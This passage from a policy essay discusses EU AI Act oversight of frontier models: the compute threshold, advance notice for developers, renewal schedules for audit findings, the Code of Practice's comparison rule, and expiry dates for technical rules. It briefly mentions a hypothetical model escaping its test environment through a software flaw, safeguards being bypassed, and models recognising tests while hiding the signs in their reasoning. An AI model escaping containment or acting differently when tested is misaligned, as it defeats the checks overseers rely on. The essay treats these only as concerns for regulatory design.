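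In February 2026 the news service MLex saw an internal Commission note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the top priority was the procedure for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. The criteria for systemic risk were among the "de-prioritised" items, although it was unclear whether the Commission had ruled out adopting them that year. These priorities favour providers of harmless large models over the search for dangerous small ones, because the Commission needs good criteria to designate a model below the threshold.

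Bertuzzi reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, despite further calls for one. In June, the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed many duties for high-risk systems but kept the original timetable for those on general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the package mostly provided more time and didn't fix the Act's problems.

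The official text of the Act, as consolidated on 27 July 2026, still set the threshold at 10^25. The AI Office's enforcement powers began six days later, so the Office started with a threshold from 2023, eighteen months after France had asked for a new one. A deadline would have helped, such as a requirement that the Commission publish a decision with reasons every year, even if it decided to change nothing.

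### Adaptability and predictability for developers

A developer plans a large training run months in advance. If a regulator lowers the threshold halfway through the run, the developer may have new duties that would have affected its choice of data or security measures. The meaning of systemic risk is also uncertain. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the AI Act turns systemic risk into a flexible legal category without resolving the uncertainty about general-purpose models. Developers therefore have to guess both how the Commission will interpret the law and where it will set the threshold.

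Advance notice would help, and its downside is fairly small. At the rates above, during six months' notice the largest training runs would grow about 2.2-fold and methods would become about 3.2 times as efficient. The regulator could individually designate any model too dangerous to leave until the new threshold took effect.

The regulator could apply the threshold that was in force when training began, so developers would know their likely tier before spending money on the run. However, a developer might rush to start training just before a new threshold takes effect. To discourage this, the old threshold could stop applying to a model a year after its release. The EU similarly gave providers of models already on the market until August 2027 to comply.

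Common duties also make an unpredictable threshold easier to tolerate, because a developer that crosses it faces a few weeks of extra checks instead of having to build a compliance department.

### Renewing the findings of checks

Checks also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change their models and the surrounding software, and people change how they use the models. They would have findings lapse when their assumptions fail. Auditors would also periodically reassess slow-moving matters such as safety culture, review major changes when they happen, and use automated monitoring for things that change constantly.

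The table gives an illustrative schedule. Each finding has a final date as well as events that end it sooner.

| Finding | What ends it early | Latest renewal |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses dangerous requests | A change to the model or its filters, or a newly published way around them | 3 months |
| The model lacks a dangerous skill even without safeguards | Further training or access to new tools | 6 months |
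| Outsiders cannot copy the weights | A break-in or a move to another data centre | 12 months |
| Managers can stop an unsafe release | A change in management or procedure | 24 months |

The final dates matter because a finding can become wrong even if the developer changes nothing. For instance, someone may find a way past safeguards that auditors failed to break three months earlier.

#### Checks after releases and incidents

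A full audit after every release would be impractical. OpenAI set six records on Epoch AI's capabilities index between August 2025 and April 2026, about one every seven weeks. An audit that took two months would usually finish after the next model had appeared. Auditors therefore have to reuse old findings that still hold and repeat only the work that a new release affects.

The amount of compute used to change a model is a poor guide to which findings about it still hold. In the earlier example, a tiny amount of further training weakened the refusals of the chemicals firm's model. Repeating a few tests would reveal such a change much more reliably than measuring compute.

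An incident should trigger checks beyond the model involved. If a model escapes its test environment through a flaw in widely used software, the regulator should ask every developer that uses the software to check its own systems. The regulator can limit these checks to claims the flaw could affect, so the other developers need not repeat their biology tests or security audits.

#### The Code's rule for similar models

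The EU's Code of Practice does not require signatories to use outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, normally one that has already gone through the full risk assessment. Signatories must make this comparison for each systemic risk. The new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must not create materially different ways for harm to occur. It must also have no known differences in design, capabilities or safeguards that are likely to increase the risk.

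This rule saves evaluators from repeating weeks of work on a smaller or slightly updated version of a familiar model. But quick benchmarks may miss an important change, and the company makes the comparison itself. A regulator that adopts a similar rule should require companies to compare each new version with the last model that outsiders tested. Otherwise, a company could compare each version with the one before and dismiss a rise of one percentage point as measurement error every time. After ten versions, the score on a hacking test could be ten points higher without any outside evaluation.

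The Code also requires signatories to update their report on a model when something seriously undermines the report's conclusions, and usually at least every six months for their most capable models. Any claim that a model is similar to a reference model should expire on the same schedule, because new evidence may show that the reference model was less safe than it seemed.

### Moving from principles to rules

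The regulator also has to keep the duties themselves up to date. Schuett and colleagues advise regulators to start mainly with principles and close oversight, and urge them to build their own expertise quickly. Their advice rests on seven assumptions, including that frontier risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules.

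These assumptions can help a regulator decide when to replace a principle with a rule. Suppose the law initially requires top-tier developers to test their models adequately for dangerous biological skills. In the first year, auditors record which methods each developer uses and which dangers those methods miss. If auditors repeatedly find that training models to refuse harmful requests hides what they can do in tests, the regulator can require developers to test a version without that training. It can leave the choice of laboratory questions open until researchers know which ones predict real ability.

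Developers may object that they cannot tell what "adequate" means in the meantime. The regulator could publish anonymized examples of acceptable and unacceptable tests, which would give developers some guidance without fixing the method too early. A small firm that enters the top tier because of one unusual model may also need the regulator to tell it early whether its planned tests are adequate.

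More seriously, principles require capable supervisors from the start. If nobody examines how a developer interprets "adequate", the developer effectively sets its own standard. A regulator with few experts might therefore write simple rules early for matters that are well understood, such as keeping test records and reporting the exact model version, and save its experts for questions that need judgement.

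Rules can also remain in force after the methods they require have stopped working well. For example, a 2025 rule requiring auditors to check a model's written reasoning for signs that it had recognised a test would already be less useful, because newer models' reasoning shows such signs less often. Each technical rule should therefore have an expiry date, perhaps two years after it takes effect. If the regulator doesn't renew the rule, the broader duty to test adequately should remain, so that developers still have to find a method that works.
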